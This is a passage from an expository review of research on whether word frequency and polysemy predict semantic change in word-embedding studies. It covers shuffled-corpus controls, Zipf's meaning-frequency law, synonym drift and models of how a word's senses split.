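|---|---|---|---|---|
| postage | mail, letter, stamp, envelope | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| bank | loan, deposit, river, mud | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
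| also | loan, river, violin, vote | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

The neighbours of *postage* all belong to one topic and mostly appear with one another. The neighbours of *bank* fall into two groups, one for each sense, with no links between the groups, so *bank* gets a higher polysemy score.

*Also* has the highest score of the three because it appears in texts about everything, although it hardly has more senses than *bank*. The real data have the same flaw. In English fiction, the ten highest-scoring words were *yet*, *always*, *even*, *little*, *called*, *also*, *sometimes*, *great*, *still* and *quite*. The lowest-scoring words included *photocopying*, *sweater*, *holster* and *postage*. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias towards words like *also* but kept the measure because it is easy to interpret.

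The bias affects how to interpret the law of innovation. The words at the top of the list are mostly adverbs, and those at the bottom are mostly nouns. The regression does not control for part of speech, because the researchers wanted the overall effect across all types of word. The polysemy coefficient may therefore partly reflect a difference between adverbs and nouns, so it is safer to say only that words with more diverse contexts had higher change scores.

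The paper also leaves a step of its method unexplained. The regression uses the logarithm of each score, but the formula makes every score negative or zero, and such numbers have no logarithm. The researchers subtracted each year's median because the typical score shifted with corpus size, but this still leaves about half of the scores below zero. Without the missing step, it is hard to say what a polysemy coefficient of 0.3 means in practice.

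### Why the polysemy effect depends on holding frequency fixed

Frequent words also tend to appear in more diverse contexts. The correlation between frequency and the polysemy score ranged from 0.45 to 0.8 across corpora. Because frequency is associated with slower change and polysemy with faster change, the two effects partly cancel out in any simple comparison.

Suppose, for illustration, that an increase of one standard deviation in polysemy raises a word's change score by 0.3, the same increase in frequency lowers it by 0.6, and the correlation between frequency and polysemy is 0.7. A word one standard deviation above average in polysemy will then, on average, be 0.7 standard deviations above average in frequency. Its polysemy raises its expected score by 0.3 and its frequency lowers it by 0.42, for a net effect of −0.12. Anyone who looked only at polysemy would conclude that polysemous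 words change more slowly. Comparing words of equal frequency reverses the result, and Hamilton and colleagues found such a reversal in their data.

Such reversals are common in statistics and can be genuine, but this one makes the law of innovation more fragile than the law of conformity. The law of innovation depends on separating the effects of frequency and polysemy, which are closely related. At a correlation of 0.8, the two share 64% of their variation, and the polysemy coefficient is estimated from the other 36%. If the relationship between frequency and change is not quite the straight line the model assumes, some of the error can end up in the polysemy coefficient.

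### Zipf's meaning-frequency law

The link between frequency and number of senses was known long before word embeddings. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf published it in 1945, and later researchers call it the meaning-frequency law:

$$m\propto f^{\delta},\qquad \delta\approx\tfrac12$$

Here $m$ is a word's number of meanings and $f$ its frequency. With an exponent of one half, a word that occurs a hundred times as often as another has ten times as many meanings. Zipf explained the pattern as a compromise between speakers, who would find it easiest to use a few words for everything, and listeners, who would prefer a separate word for each meaning.

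*Zipf's laws of meaning in Catalan* (Català, Baixeries and colleagues, 2021) explains that Zipf derived this relationship from two other patterns instead of measuring it directly. Both patterns use a word's rank, where the most frequent word has rank 1. Frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, and the number of meanings is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of rank. Together, these patterns imply that the number of meanings grows with the square root of frequency. In Catalan, this derivation worked poorly when the researchers fitted one exponent to the whole vocabulary, and better when they fitted separate exponents to common and rarer words.

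Zipf divided a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words into groups of 500 or 1,000 and averaged the number of dictionary meanings in each group. He measured an exponent of 0.466 for rank, which he rounded to one half. Bond, Janz and colleagues repeated the exercise in eight languages in *Testing Zipf’s meaning-frequency law with wordnets as sense inventories* (2019). They took the number of senses from wordnets, databases that group words by meaning, and varied the size of the groups. The table gives some of their results for the share of variation in the number of meanings that rank explains, with both variables on a logarithmic scale.

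| Corpus | Groups of 500 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 50 | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, web | 98% | 94% | 90% | 22% |
| English, Reuters news | 98% | 90% | 81% | 11% |
| Spanish, web | 94% | 86% | 81% | 26% |
| French, web | 98% | 94% | 90% | 4% |
| Chinese, web | 86% | 61% | 45% | 6% |

Zipf's law describes large groups of words very well but is nearly useless for predicting how many senses an individual word has. The same caution applies to the laws of conformity and innovation, because with enough data points a regression coefficient can be highly significant even if the model predicts individual words badly.

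Zipf's law also seems to conflict with the law of conformity, since frequent words have many senses but are supposed to change slowly. Part of the explanation may be that a common word can gain a minor sense while its average vector barely moves.

### Contextual diversity without a dictionary

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf’s Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, tested Zipf's idea without counting senses at all. They took BERT's vectors for all of a word's occurrences in a corpus, rescaled them to length 1 and averaged them. If all of them point the same way, the average also has length 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and the average is shorter. Two vectors at right angles, for example, have an average of length 0.71. The researchers converted this length, $l$, into a measure of contextual diversity, $v$:

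$$v=\frac1\kappa,\qquad \kappa\approx\frac{l\,(D-l^2)}{1-l^2}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions in each vector, and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around one direction. When $D$ is 1,024, a drop in $l$ from 0.9 to 0.6 makes a word's contextual diversity about five times as high.

They averaged over groups of 100 words and found that diversity rises with frequency as a power law in English and Japanese, and in Bible translations in 24 languages. But the exponents were small. In American texts from the 2000s, the exponent was 0.056, so a word 100 times as frequent as another has only about 29% more diversity. This is not directly comparable with Zipf's tenfold difference, because $v$ does not count senses.

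The researchers also ran the analysis on random vectors, one for each occurrence of a word in the corpus. The power law fitted almost perfectly, with an exponent of 0.5, because the average of $n$ random directions has a length of about $1/\sqrt n$, so $v$ grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. A power law between frequency and diversity can therefore arise even when the vectors carry no meaning. This effect is probably small for real words, because their vectors point in broadly similar directions and the analysis included only words that occurred more than 100 times. The law disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the corpus into random order, which suggests that real contexts matter.

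The result also depends on the language model. Smaller versions of BERT gave exponents that were close to zero or negative. The correlation between contextual diversity $v$ and the number of senses in the English WordNet was only moderate even for the largest version (0.42), and was close to zero for the smallest (−0.05).

Comparing the diversity of two particular words is harder still. The natural test is to mix the two words' vectors, split them at random many times, and check whether the real difference in spread is unusually large. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) shows that this test produces false alarms, because the two words' vectors usually point in different directions and mixing them distorts the comparison. Turning one word's vectors to match the other's average direction first reduced the false alarm rate by 32.5%.

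### Prototypicality

Under a third proposed law, the law of prototypicality, words near the centre of a category of similar meanings change more slowly than those at its edge. The law draws on the theory that people organise categories around typical examples. A sparrow, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

*A bottom up approach to category mapping and meaning change* (Dubossarsky, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) clustered the 7,000 most frequent words in a sample of English fiction by their skip-gram vectors. One cluster contained *sword*, *spear* and *dagger*, at cosine distances of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 from its centre, which made *sword* the most typical of the three. The further a word was from the centre of its cluster, the more its vector tended to move over the next decade. The correlation was above 0.3, so distance from the centre accounted for roughly a tenth of the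 variation in how far the vectors moved.

The correlation was strongest with about 3,500 clusters, or an average of two words in each. The words in a two-word cluster are usually about equally far from its centre, so it is hard to see what it means for either to be typical of the category. The distance from the centre may mostly measure whether a word has a close neighbour.

*Evolution of emotion semantics* (2021) provides more direct support, but from a narrower set of words. Words more representative of the category "emotion" changed more slowly over the past century, even after the researchers accounted for frequency. This may not hold for words outside that category.

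The 2018 survey by Kutuzov and colleagues also lists a proposal about the pace of change rather than which words change fastest. Eger and Mehler found that in English, German and Latin texts, the similarity between a word's current and earlier meanings tends to fall linearly over time.

### Do synonyms drift apart?

Two older laws make opposite predictions about synonyms. Under the law of differentiation, which the French linguist Michel Bréal argued for in 1897, either synonyms diverge in meaning or one of them disappears. *Spread* and *broadcast*, for example, were once synonyms in farming. The law of parallel change, which goes back to work by Gustaf Stern in 1921, is that related words tend to change together. For example, *swiftly* and its synonyms moved from "rapidly" to "immediately".

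Xu and Kemp (2015), in *A Computational Evaluation of Two Laws of Semantic Change*, compared two proposed laws of semantic change on English texts from the 1890s to the 1990s. They took synonyms from old reference books and kept only pairs in which both words had changed more than average. They matched each pair with a control pair whose words were closer in meaning in the 1890s and had changed less since. By the 1990s, the control words were further apart in meaning, on average, than the synonyms. Xu and Kemp took this as evidence for parallel change.

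*A Tale of Two Laws of Semantic Change* (Liétard, Keller and Denis, 2023) pointed out that this design favours parallel change. Requiring both words to have changed excludes cases such as *spread* and *broadcast*, where only one did. The choice of control pairs may add another bias. Some, such as *lonely* and *western*, had similar contexts in the 1890s only by coincidence, so they would probably have drifted apart under either law.

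Liétard and colleagues instead compared reference works from both ends of the period. They took 5,685 pairs of synonyms from an 1896 thesaurus and checked whether WordNet, which dates from the 1990s, still lists them as synonyms. Only 15.1% of the pairs were still listed. In another 22.1%, one word is now a broader term for the other, as *seat* is for *bench*. The researchers estimated that between 55% and 80% of synonyms had differentiated, depending on the part of speech and on how they treated the broader-term pairs.

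This evidence favours differentiation, but the two reference books may differ in what counts as a synonym. The thesaurus was a tool for writers who wanted to avoid repetition, so it listed words generously, and it may well have included *seat* under *bench*. WordNet is stricter, so some pairs may have dropped out without any change in how people used them. On the other hand, the study left out words that had disappeared by the 1990s, which Bréal would have counted in favour of his law. The pairs that survived are not necessarily examples of parallel change either, since many may not have changed at all.

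Word embeddings helped only a little in predicting which pairs had remained synonyms. Liétard and colleagues trained several models on this task and averaged each model's accuracy on pairs that had remained synonyms and its accuracy on pairs that had not, so guessing would score 50%. A model that used only the words' frequencies scored 55%, and the best models, which combined frequency with distances between vectors, reached 62%. The control-pair method, adapted from Xu and Kemp, scored 50%.

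## What remains of the laws in a corpus where nothing changed

The laws of conformity and innovation are both based on distances between word vectors. Vectors trained on two samples of text differ slightly for every word, even if its use hasn't changed, because each sample is limited. If these random differences are larger for rare words, they could produce the law of conformity without any semantic change.

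Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested this possibility with control corpora built so that no meaning could have changed between their parts. They argued that an effect supports a law of semantic change only if it disappears, or at least becomes much weaker, in such a corpus.

### Two control corpora

The researchers started with five-word sequences from English fiction in Google Books. They drew 10 million sequences from each year between 1900 and 1999 and grouped them by decade. Taking the same number from each year kept the years with the most books from dominating the sample.

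To make one control corpus, they shuffled these sequences at random across the ten decades. Every "decade" of the shuffled corpus therefore contains text from the whole century. *Broadcast* appears near *seed* and *radio* in about the same proportions in each "decade", so its meaning cannot change from one to the next.

The other corpus consisted of 30 random samples of 10 million sequences each, drawn from all 250 million sequences from 1999. A word's change score was the average cosine distance between its vectors from different samples.

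As expected of a control, the shuffled corpus had lower average change scores than the real corpus, and these scores varied less and stayed the same from decade to decade. But they were always clearly above zero, so the method measured semantic change where there was none.

### Results for frequency and polysemy

In the real corpus, the correlation between frequency and change score was −0.748. Frequent words appeared to change less, as the law of conformity predicts. In the shuffled corpus, the correlation was −0.747.

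The researchers also repeated Hamilton and colleagues' regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, first with frequency alone and then with polysemy added. They again measured polysemy by how rarely a word's neighbours appear together. All variables are in standard deviations, so the coefficients are not directly comparable with the original ones.

| | SVD, real | SVD, shuffled | PPMI, real | PPMI, shuffled |
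|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency alone** | | | | |
| Frequency coefficient | −0.91 | −0.75 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Variance explained | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| **Frequency and polysemy** | | | | |
| Frequency coefficient | −1.22 | −1.12 | −0.69 | 0.53 |
| Polysemy coefficient | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.52 |
| Variance explained | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |

With SVD vectors, most of the apparent law of conformity remains in a shuffled corpus, where nothing changed. Frequency alone explains 11 percentage points more of the variance in the real corpus than in the shuffled one, and frequency and polysemy together explain 8 points more. The evidence for the law of innovation is weaker. Adding polysemy raises the explained variance by one point in the real corpus and by four in the shuffled one, and the coefficient of polysemy is almost the same in both.

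The 11 points may not reflect real change. Squaring the simple correlations gives 56% for both corpora, so the difference appears only in the regression. The regression gives each word its own baseline, so it relies more on how each word's frequency rises and falls over the century. Shuffling evens out those rises and falls, which may account for part of the difference.

The researchers also tested the law of prototypicality, which Dubossarsky had helped propose two years earlier. With SVD vectors, frequency and prototypicality together explained 65% of the variance in the real corpus and 60% in the shuffled one. The prototypicality coefficient was nearly the same in both, at 0.22 and 0.21. They concluded that the effect was probably real but much smaller than the original study had reported.

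### What compression does to rare words

The samples from 1999 allowed the researchers to see at which step the spurious link between frequency and change arises. They calculated the correlation after each step in building the vectors:

| Vectors | Correlation between frequency and "change" within 1999 |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | −0.915 |
| PPMI | −0.295 |
| SVD | −0.793 |

PPMI weighting removed most of the link between word frequency and measured change, and SVD brought it back. Comparing each word's PPMI vector with its compressed version showed that SVD had distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones. Rare words therefore had less consistent vectors across samples, so they seemed to change more.

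### The reversed signs for PPMI

In the regression table, the PPMI results are quite different from the SVD results, although Dubossarsky and colleagues describe the two patterns as similar. With frequency as the only predictor, the PPMI effect is small in the real corpus and absent in the shuffled control, so it passes their own test despite its size. With polysemy added to the model, both coefficients change sign between the two corpora.

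The reversed signs probably result from the close relationship between frequency and polysemy. For standardised variables, the explained variance is approximately

$$R^2=\beta_f^2+\beta_d^2+2r\,\beta_f\,\beta_d$$

where $r$ is the correlation between frequency and polysemy. The PPMI figures for either corpus give an $r$ of about 0.93. A word one standard deviation above average in frequency is then, on average, 0.93 above average in polysemy. In the shuffled corpus, its frequency raises its expected change score by 0.53 and its polysemy lowers it by 0.48, for a net effect of 0.05. This almost matches the coefficient of 0.06 for frequency alone. The two large coefficients nearly cancel out, and they matter only for words that are unusually polysemous, or unusually unpolysemous, for their frequency.

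The same calculation for the real corpus gives −0.23, which suggests that the law of conformity holds only weakly. The polysemy coefficient of 0.49 is poor evidence for the law of innovation, though, because a corpus with no change produced an equally large coefficient with the opposite sign.

The samples from 1999 make even the weak law of conformity uncertain. Their correlation of −0.295 means that frequency explains about 9% of the variance, as much as in the real corpus. With PPMI vectors, the effect disappears in one control corpus and appears at full strength in the other. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the scores for 1999 are averages over many pairs of samples, and averaging tends to strengthen a correlation.

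### Why noise imitates both laws

Dubossarsky and colleagues also approached the problem mathematically. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are vectors for the same word from two independent samples of the same text, both rescaled to length 1. Their Lemma 1 gives the expected cosine distance between them:

$$E\left[1-\cos(x,y)\right]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

The right side is the total variance, which adds up how much each number in the vector varies from sample to sample. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance. For two independent draws from the same distribution, the average squared distance is twice the total variance, so the expected cosine distance equals the total variance. It is therefore zero only if every sample gives exactly the same vector. This result holds for any type of word vector.

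The effect can be large. Suppose a word always appears next to either *loan* or *deposit*, with equal probability, and its vector counts how often each occurs. If two samples each contain one occurrence of the word, they have the same neighbour half the time, for a distance of 0, and different neighbours half the time, for a distance of 1, so the expected distance is 0.50.

With two observations per sample, the two samples point in the same direction with probability 3/8, which gives a distance of 0. With probability 1/8, one contains only *loan* and the other only *deposit*, which gives a distance of 1. In the remaining half of cases, one sample is mixed and the other is not, which gives a distance of 0.29. The expected distance is 1/8 + 0.29/2, or 0.27. With four observations per sample, it falls to 0.17.

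Now suppose the word has a second sense, as *bank* does, and appears next to *loan*, *deposit*, *river* or *mud* with equal probability. Two samples can then differ in more ways, so the expected distance between them is larger.

| Observations per sample | One sense, two neighbours | Two senses, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

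This example reproduces both laws even though nothing in it changes. Words lower in the table are more frequent and seem to change less. In each row, the word with two senses seems to change more than the equally frequent word with one. When the number of observations, n, is large, the distance is close to 1/n for the word with one sense and 3/n for the word with two. This is a power law, the same form that Hamilton and colleagues reported for real change.

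The paper's Lemmas 2 and 3 extend these two patterns to longer count vectors. The expected distance falls as the number of observations rises (Lemma 2) and, under certain conditions, grows with the number of senses (Lemma 3). Lemma 3 requires each sense to have its own typical neighbours, alongside some that all senses share. It holds, for example, when the senses are about equally common and their own neighbours are much more common than the shared ones. It can fail if a new sense nearly always appears beside the same word, as in a fixed phrase, because the samples may then become more alike. Both proofs are approximate because they keep only the first terms of a series, and they cover raw counts but not PPMI, SVD or skip-gram vectors.

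Lemma 1 suggests, as a precaution, estimating a word's variance from repeated samples and ignoring any change score no larger than that variance. Users also need to control for frequency, so Fedorova and colleagues publish each target word's frequency in all three periods of their web corpora.

### The dispute over skip-gram

Hamilton and colleagues had foreseen part of this criticism. They avoided SVD for the regression because it could make frequent words look too stable. Instead, they used skip-gram vectors and initialized each decade's vectors with the previous decade's values.

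Dubossarsky and colleagues worked mainly with SVD vectors. They report in a footnote that skip-gram gave similar results for the samples from 1999, and they expected their conclusions to apply to it because its training implicitly compresses a table much like the PPMI table. But in their closing discussion they leave the question of whether skip-gram has such biases to future research.

Their paper does not mention starting one period's training from another period's vectors. The samples from 1999 also have no order, so none has a natural predecessor. The experiment shows that noise in SVD vectors can produce the same pattern as the law of conformity, but it apparently did not test the setup that produced the original coefficients.

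As Hamilton and colleagues acknowledged, that setup may make frequent words seem to change more, the reverse of the law of conformity, because training updates their vectors more often. Later studies suggest that this bias can be serious.

Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019), in *A Wind of Change*, compared several methods with human ratings of how much 22 German words changed in meaning between 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. Skip-gram vectors initialised with those from the earlier period did not help rank the words, as their average correlation with the ratings was −0.017. The researchers suspected that the scores mostly reflected how often each word occurred in the later texts.

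Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, measured this bias. The link between frequency and distance grew stronger as they added dimensions and disappeared when they reduced every target word to 200 occurrences. With a well-chosen number of dimensions for each language, the method's average correlation with the human rankings was 0.58, slightly above the 0.56 for separately trained vectors with Procrustes alignment. So the method can work, but it is sensitive to its settings. Hamilton and colleagues used 300 dimensions, which was too many for several of the corpora in the 2020 study.

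If frequent words got inflated change scores in the original study, the law of conformity could be stronger than reported. This is speculative, because none of these studies repeated the original regression on a shuffled corpus using the same kind of training.

### Weaknesses of shuffling as a control

Shuffling can overstate the noise. Schlechtweg and colleagues point out that a word that had one sense early on and another later has both senses in every part of a shuffled corpus. Words with more senses tend to have noisier vectors, so the control may be noisiest for the words that changed most. The real effect would then look smaller than it is.

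A corpus where nothing changed can also understate the noise, because it removes changes in a word's frequency. *Modelling interaction in the lexicon* describes a test of how such changes affect distances, using 100 nouns in American texts from 2000–2009. In each trial, the researcher relabelled a random portion of a noun's occurrences as a different word, then compared this copy with the noun. For a noun with 1,000 occurrences, the copy might have 496. All five measures showed some change between the noun and its copy, although PPMI was the least affected. The paper also reports that PPMI was poor at recognising synonyms, so low noise alone does not make it a good measure.

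A word that suddenly becomes rarer in a real corpus shows some spurious change that it does not show in the shuffled corpus. This could account for part of the 8 to 11 points that remained in the 2017 experiment. Shuffling also removes differences in topic and book selection, which affect a word's contexts in the real corpus without necessarily changing its meaning.

Another experiment by Schlechtweg and colleagues shows how misleading frequency can be. They shuffled the sentences containing their 22 German words between the two periods. The correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.816 to 0.180, as it should. They then did the same for 22 words whose meanings differ between general web pages and recipes. German *Form*, for example, usually means "shape", but in recipes it means a baking tin. This time the correlation barely changed, from 0.767 before shuffling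 to 0.763 after.

Frequency was probably part of the reason. The words' frequency in the recipes correlated with the human ranking at −0.51, so a model could do well by picking up frequency instead of meaning. When the researchers cut every word to about 50 occurrences, the model's correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.576, so frequency left much of it unexplained. A high correlation with human judgments is therefore not enough to show that a model measures meaning.

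### Temporal referencing

Another approach is to reduce the noise instead of estimating it afterwards. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) tested temporal referencing, a method that removes the need to rotate one decade's vectors to match another's.

The method merges all the decades into one corpus and labels each word under study with its decade, so *computer* in a text from the 1920s becomes *computer-1920*. When the word appears as a neighbour of another word, it keeps its ordinary form. A single training run then gives *computer-1920* and *computer-1960* separate vectors in the same space. The neighbours' vectors are more reliable because they draw on text from all the decades, but the method assumes that the neighbours' meanings stay fairly stable.

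The researchers compared this with the usual alignment on American texts from the 1920s to the 1970s. They subtracted the average distance in a shuffled corpus from the average distance in the real one and treated the difference as real change.

| Vectors | Usual alignment | Temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| PPMI | 0.028 | 0.033 |

PPMI vectors never need rotating, so their small gain must come from the more reliable neighbours. Skip-gram vectors gained much more, and the researchers concluded that rotating them adds a good deal of noise.

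### Simulated changes of meaning

To test whether less noise leads to better detection, the same researchers created artificial changes of meaning. They shuffled recent American texts and divided them into seven artificial periods. They then gave some words a new sense by adding contexts from another word. For example, they took sentences containing *creator* and replaced that word with *maker*. The first two periods included none of the other word's sentences. The share included then rose by 25 percentage points per period, reached 100% in the sixth and stayed there in the seventh.

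They did this for 356 pairs of words, of which 196 had related meanings, such as *maker* and *creator*, and 160 did not, such as *shoulders* and *horde*. They also created 356 control words that became more frequent in the same way but gained only sentences from their own normal use. These control words make it possible to distinguish an increase in frequency from a new sense.

Each word had six distances between consecutive periods. The researchers counted a word as changed if the largest distance was at one of the four steps in which they added sentences, and as stable otherwise. Random guessing would therefore be right for 67% of changed words and 33% of stable ones.

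| Words classified correctly | Skip-gram, usual alignment | Skip-gram, temporal referencing | PPMI, usual alignment | PPMI, temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 37% | 57% | 52% | 54% |
| Changed, unrelated sense | 86% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Changed, related sense | 78% | 78% | 73% | 73% |

With the usual alignment, skip-gram barely beat guessing on stable words. Temporal referencing improved this result considerably, but it was no better at detecting related senses. This matters because real words often gain senses close to the ones they already have.

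The control words also provide direct evidence of the frequency problem. Their average distance fell steadily as they became more frequent, although the researchers had not changed their meanings. Lemma 2 predicts this pattern.

Temporal referencing also better separated real words that had changed from those that had not. On a small set of 13 changed and 19 stable words, the average skip-gram distance of the changed words was 38% higher than that of the stable ones with the usual alignment, and 50% higher with temporal referencing.

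Other tests were less favourable. Schlechtweg and colleagues tried a very similar method, word injection, on the 22 German words with human ratings from two periods. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.468, against 0.618 for Procrustes alignment. Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change*, found that the best method depended on the language and on whether they first trained the vectors on additional text. *Time-Out* also did not repeat the regressions for frequency and polysemy, so it may improve measurement but provides no new estimate of either law.

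### How much of each law survives

The most favourable evidence for the law of conformity comes from *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier's (2020) master's thesis at the University of Heidelberg. Rettenmeier repeated the frequency regression on 20 decades of American texts and on a shuffled version of them, using only words that occurred at least 500 times in both periods being compared.

Training the same method twice on the same text gives different vectors, because the process involves random choices. Rettenmeier therefore trained each method 32 times per period, then aligned and averaged the vectors. Besides skip-gram, the thesis covers GloVe, which learns from a table of counts, and fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words. The table shows the share of the variance in change scores that frequency explained.

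| Method | Training runs averaged | Real corpus | Shuffled corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 1 | 30% | 7% |
| Skip-gram | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% |

Averaging weakened the effect of frequency in the shuffled corpus for every method, but not in the real one. With averaged skip-gram vectors, the frequency coefficient was −0.58 in the real corpus and 0.02 in the shuffled one. Random noise alone is unlikely to produce this difference. Even a single run of skip-gram gave a much weaker spurious effect than the 2017 footnote suggests. The two studies used different texts and selections of words, which may explain the disagreement.

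The thesis covers only one corpus, and its shuffled version has the weaknesses described above. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives only a rough measure of the real effect, because each study standardised the scores separately for each corpus. As a result, 31% of the variance in one corpus is not the same amount of change as 31% in the other.

With these reservations, real and shuffled corpora differ by 8 to 11 percentage points in the 2017 experiment with SVD vectors, and by 27 to 37 points with Rettenmeier's averaged vectors. Kutuzov and colleagues summarised the 2017 experiment in their 2018 survey as showing that the laws "are not valid". That goes further than Dubossarsky and colleagues, who concluded that frequency probably plays a real but small role. They also thought a small effect more plausible than a large one, because social, political and technological changes affect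 meanings too.

The law of conformity therefore seems likely to reflect a modest real effect, at least in English, though the size of that effect depends heavily on the type of vector. The law of innovation has much less support. Rettenmeier did not test it. In the 2017 experiment, polysemy explained only one percentage point of variance beyond frequency in the real corpus, less than it did in the corpus where nothing had changed.

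## Other evidence on frequency, and why it might matter

Researchers have also studied the effects of frequency and polysemy using language family trees, dictionaries, tweets and word networks. Their results only partly agree, but they help explain why frequent words would be more stable, which change scores alone cannot do.

### How fast languages replace words

English *tail*, German *Schwanz* and French *queue* are historically unrelated, but *two*, *zwei* and *deux* all descend from the same ancient word. Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, tried to explain why speakers replace some words more often than others. They took 200 basic meanings in 87 Indo-European languages and grouped the words for each meaning by common ancestry. If a meaning has many unrelated words, speakers must have replaced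 its word often, and the researchers used the languages' family tree to estimate the rate. They then compared these rates with how often people use the words in modern English, Spanish, Russian and Greek. Frequent words had lasted longer, and frequency accounted for about half of the variation in replacement rates.

The study did not use word vectors, so noise in them cannot explain this result. But replacing a word is different from changing its meaning. Turney and Mohammad (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Words*, distinguish "same meaning, new word" from "same word, new meaning". English speakers' replacement of *niman* with *take*, from Old Norse, is an example of the first, and the change in the meaning of *broadcast* is an example of the second. The two processes sometimes overlap, as when *dog* displaced *hound* as the general word for the animal, which made *dog* broader and *hound*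 narrower. Still, a low rate of replacement mainly shows that speakers keep a word, and its meaning may change even so. The wording of the payment agents' agreement is fixed, so only changes in meaning can affect it.

Later evidence on replacement is mixed. *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms*, by Rácz, Passmore and colleagues, found that replacement was linked to frequency for 10 kinship categories in 47 Indo-European languages. Pagel and Meade reported in 2018 that speakers of Bantu and Austronesian languages also replace the words for one to five unusually slowly, which FORRT's atlas of replications counts as a successful replication. That finding concerns five number words, though, not frequency in general. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* instead followed single languages through time, using 1,147 pairs of words from Latin and Spanish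 and 1,231 from Classical and Modern Greek. The researchers scored each pair on a six-point scale, from ordinary sound change up to borrowing from another language, and found only a weak negative correlation between score and frequency.

*Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, as when Russian *ruka* means both hand and arm. Colexification is closer to semantic change, because a word that gains or loses a concept has changed its meaning. In dictionary data from Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic languages, pairs of more frequent concepts changed faster. The families also differed considerably, so local culture and contact between neighbouring languages may matter too.

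### A model of how senses multiply

*Seeing through the mess* (Baumann, Stephan and Roth, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how one sense of a word becomes several. Baumann's talk on this and related work, *Frequent words are semantically more stable than rare ones* (2024), explains it with the word *mess*, which once meant a portion of food.

The model starts with a single sense of a word, which has a position on some scale of meaning, such as how pleasant it is. An equation tracks how many speakers use the word in this sense. The number grows when people hear the word and adopt it, so a frequent word has more opportunities to spread. Senses at some positions on the scale are easier to pass on than senses at others.

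Next, a few speakers begin to use the word slightly differently, say for a disgusting portion of food. Whether the new use spreads depends partly on conformism, which is whether speakers prefer the more common use or the less common one, and partly on discriminability, which is how easily people can tell the two uses apart.

If this happens many times, the meaning drifts towards the position that is easiest to pass on. It stays there if every variant does worse than the established use. If variants instead do better than the established use while they are rare, neither use replaces the other, and the word ends up with two senses. Biologists use the same mathematics to study how one species splits into two, and call a position where this happens a branching point.

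A simplified formula, for illustration only, shows how the ingredients interact. Suppose the established sense is already at the easiest position, and a rare variant differs from it by a small amount $d$. The variant's growth rate is then roughly

$$g\approx\left(ck-\tfrac12 af\right)d^2$$

Here $f$ is the word's frequency, $a$ is how quickly a use becomes harder to pass on as it moves away from the easiest position, $c$ is the strength of non-conformism and $k$ is discriminability. With $a=k=1$ and $c=0.2$, the result is positive ($0.1\,d^2$) when $f=0.2$, so the variant spreads and the sense splits. When $f=1$, the result is negative ($-0.3\,d^2$) and the variant dies out. Each use of a word favours the easier sense over the harder one, so the harder sense's disadvantage grows with frequency. If speakers are conformist, $c$ is negative and the sense never splits, however rare the word is.

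The published model makes the same three predictions, that low frequency, strong non-conformism and high discriminability each favour splitting. The researchers tested them on about 3,500 English words from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They used estimates, based on the Oxford English Dictionary and American texts, of the share of each word's uses that belonged to each of its senses in each decade. They measured polysemy as the number of senses, as the diversity of the shares, or with the clustering coefficient that Hamilton and colleagues had used. They took the slope of this measure over the decades as the word's tendency to gain senses. They also tried alternative measures of the other variables, and the predictions held in all twelve combinations of measures.

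The combinations share the same words and much of the same text, so these are not twelve independent confirmations. Sampling may also contribute to the pattern. The American corpus is smaller in its early decades, and a small sample of a rare word easily misses some of its senses. If those senses turn up later, when there is more text, the word seems to have gained them.

Berdicevskis reached the opposite conclusion about frequency in *Older English Words Are More Polysemous*, after counting the current meanings of 102,337 nouns, 44,704 adjectives and 16,101 verbs in the Oxford English Dictionary. Older words had more meanings. For adjectives, the number rose by roughly 10% with each century of age. The difference between old and new words was larger among frequent words, which suggests that frequent words gain senses faster.

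The two results may be compatible, because Berdicevskis used modern frequency, whereas Baumann's team used frequencies from the period under study. A word that gains a sense can be used on more occasions. *Frequency patterns of semantic change* (Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal, 2017) examined about 400 cases in which a word or construction gained a meaning, and linked such gains to a rise in frequency. A word may therefore be frequent today because it gained senses earlier. This would also help to explain Zipf's meaning-frequency law, since frequent words could have many senses even if being frequent does not help a word to gain more.

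### Frequency and meaning in slang

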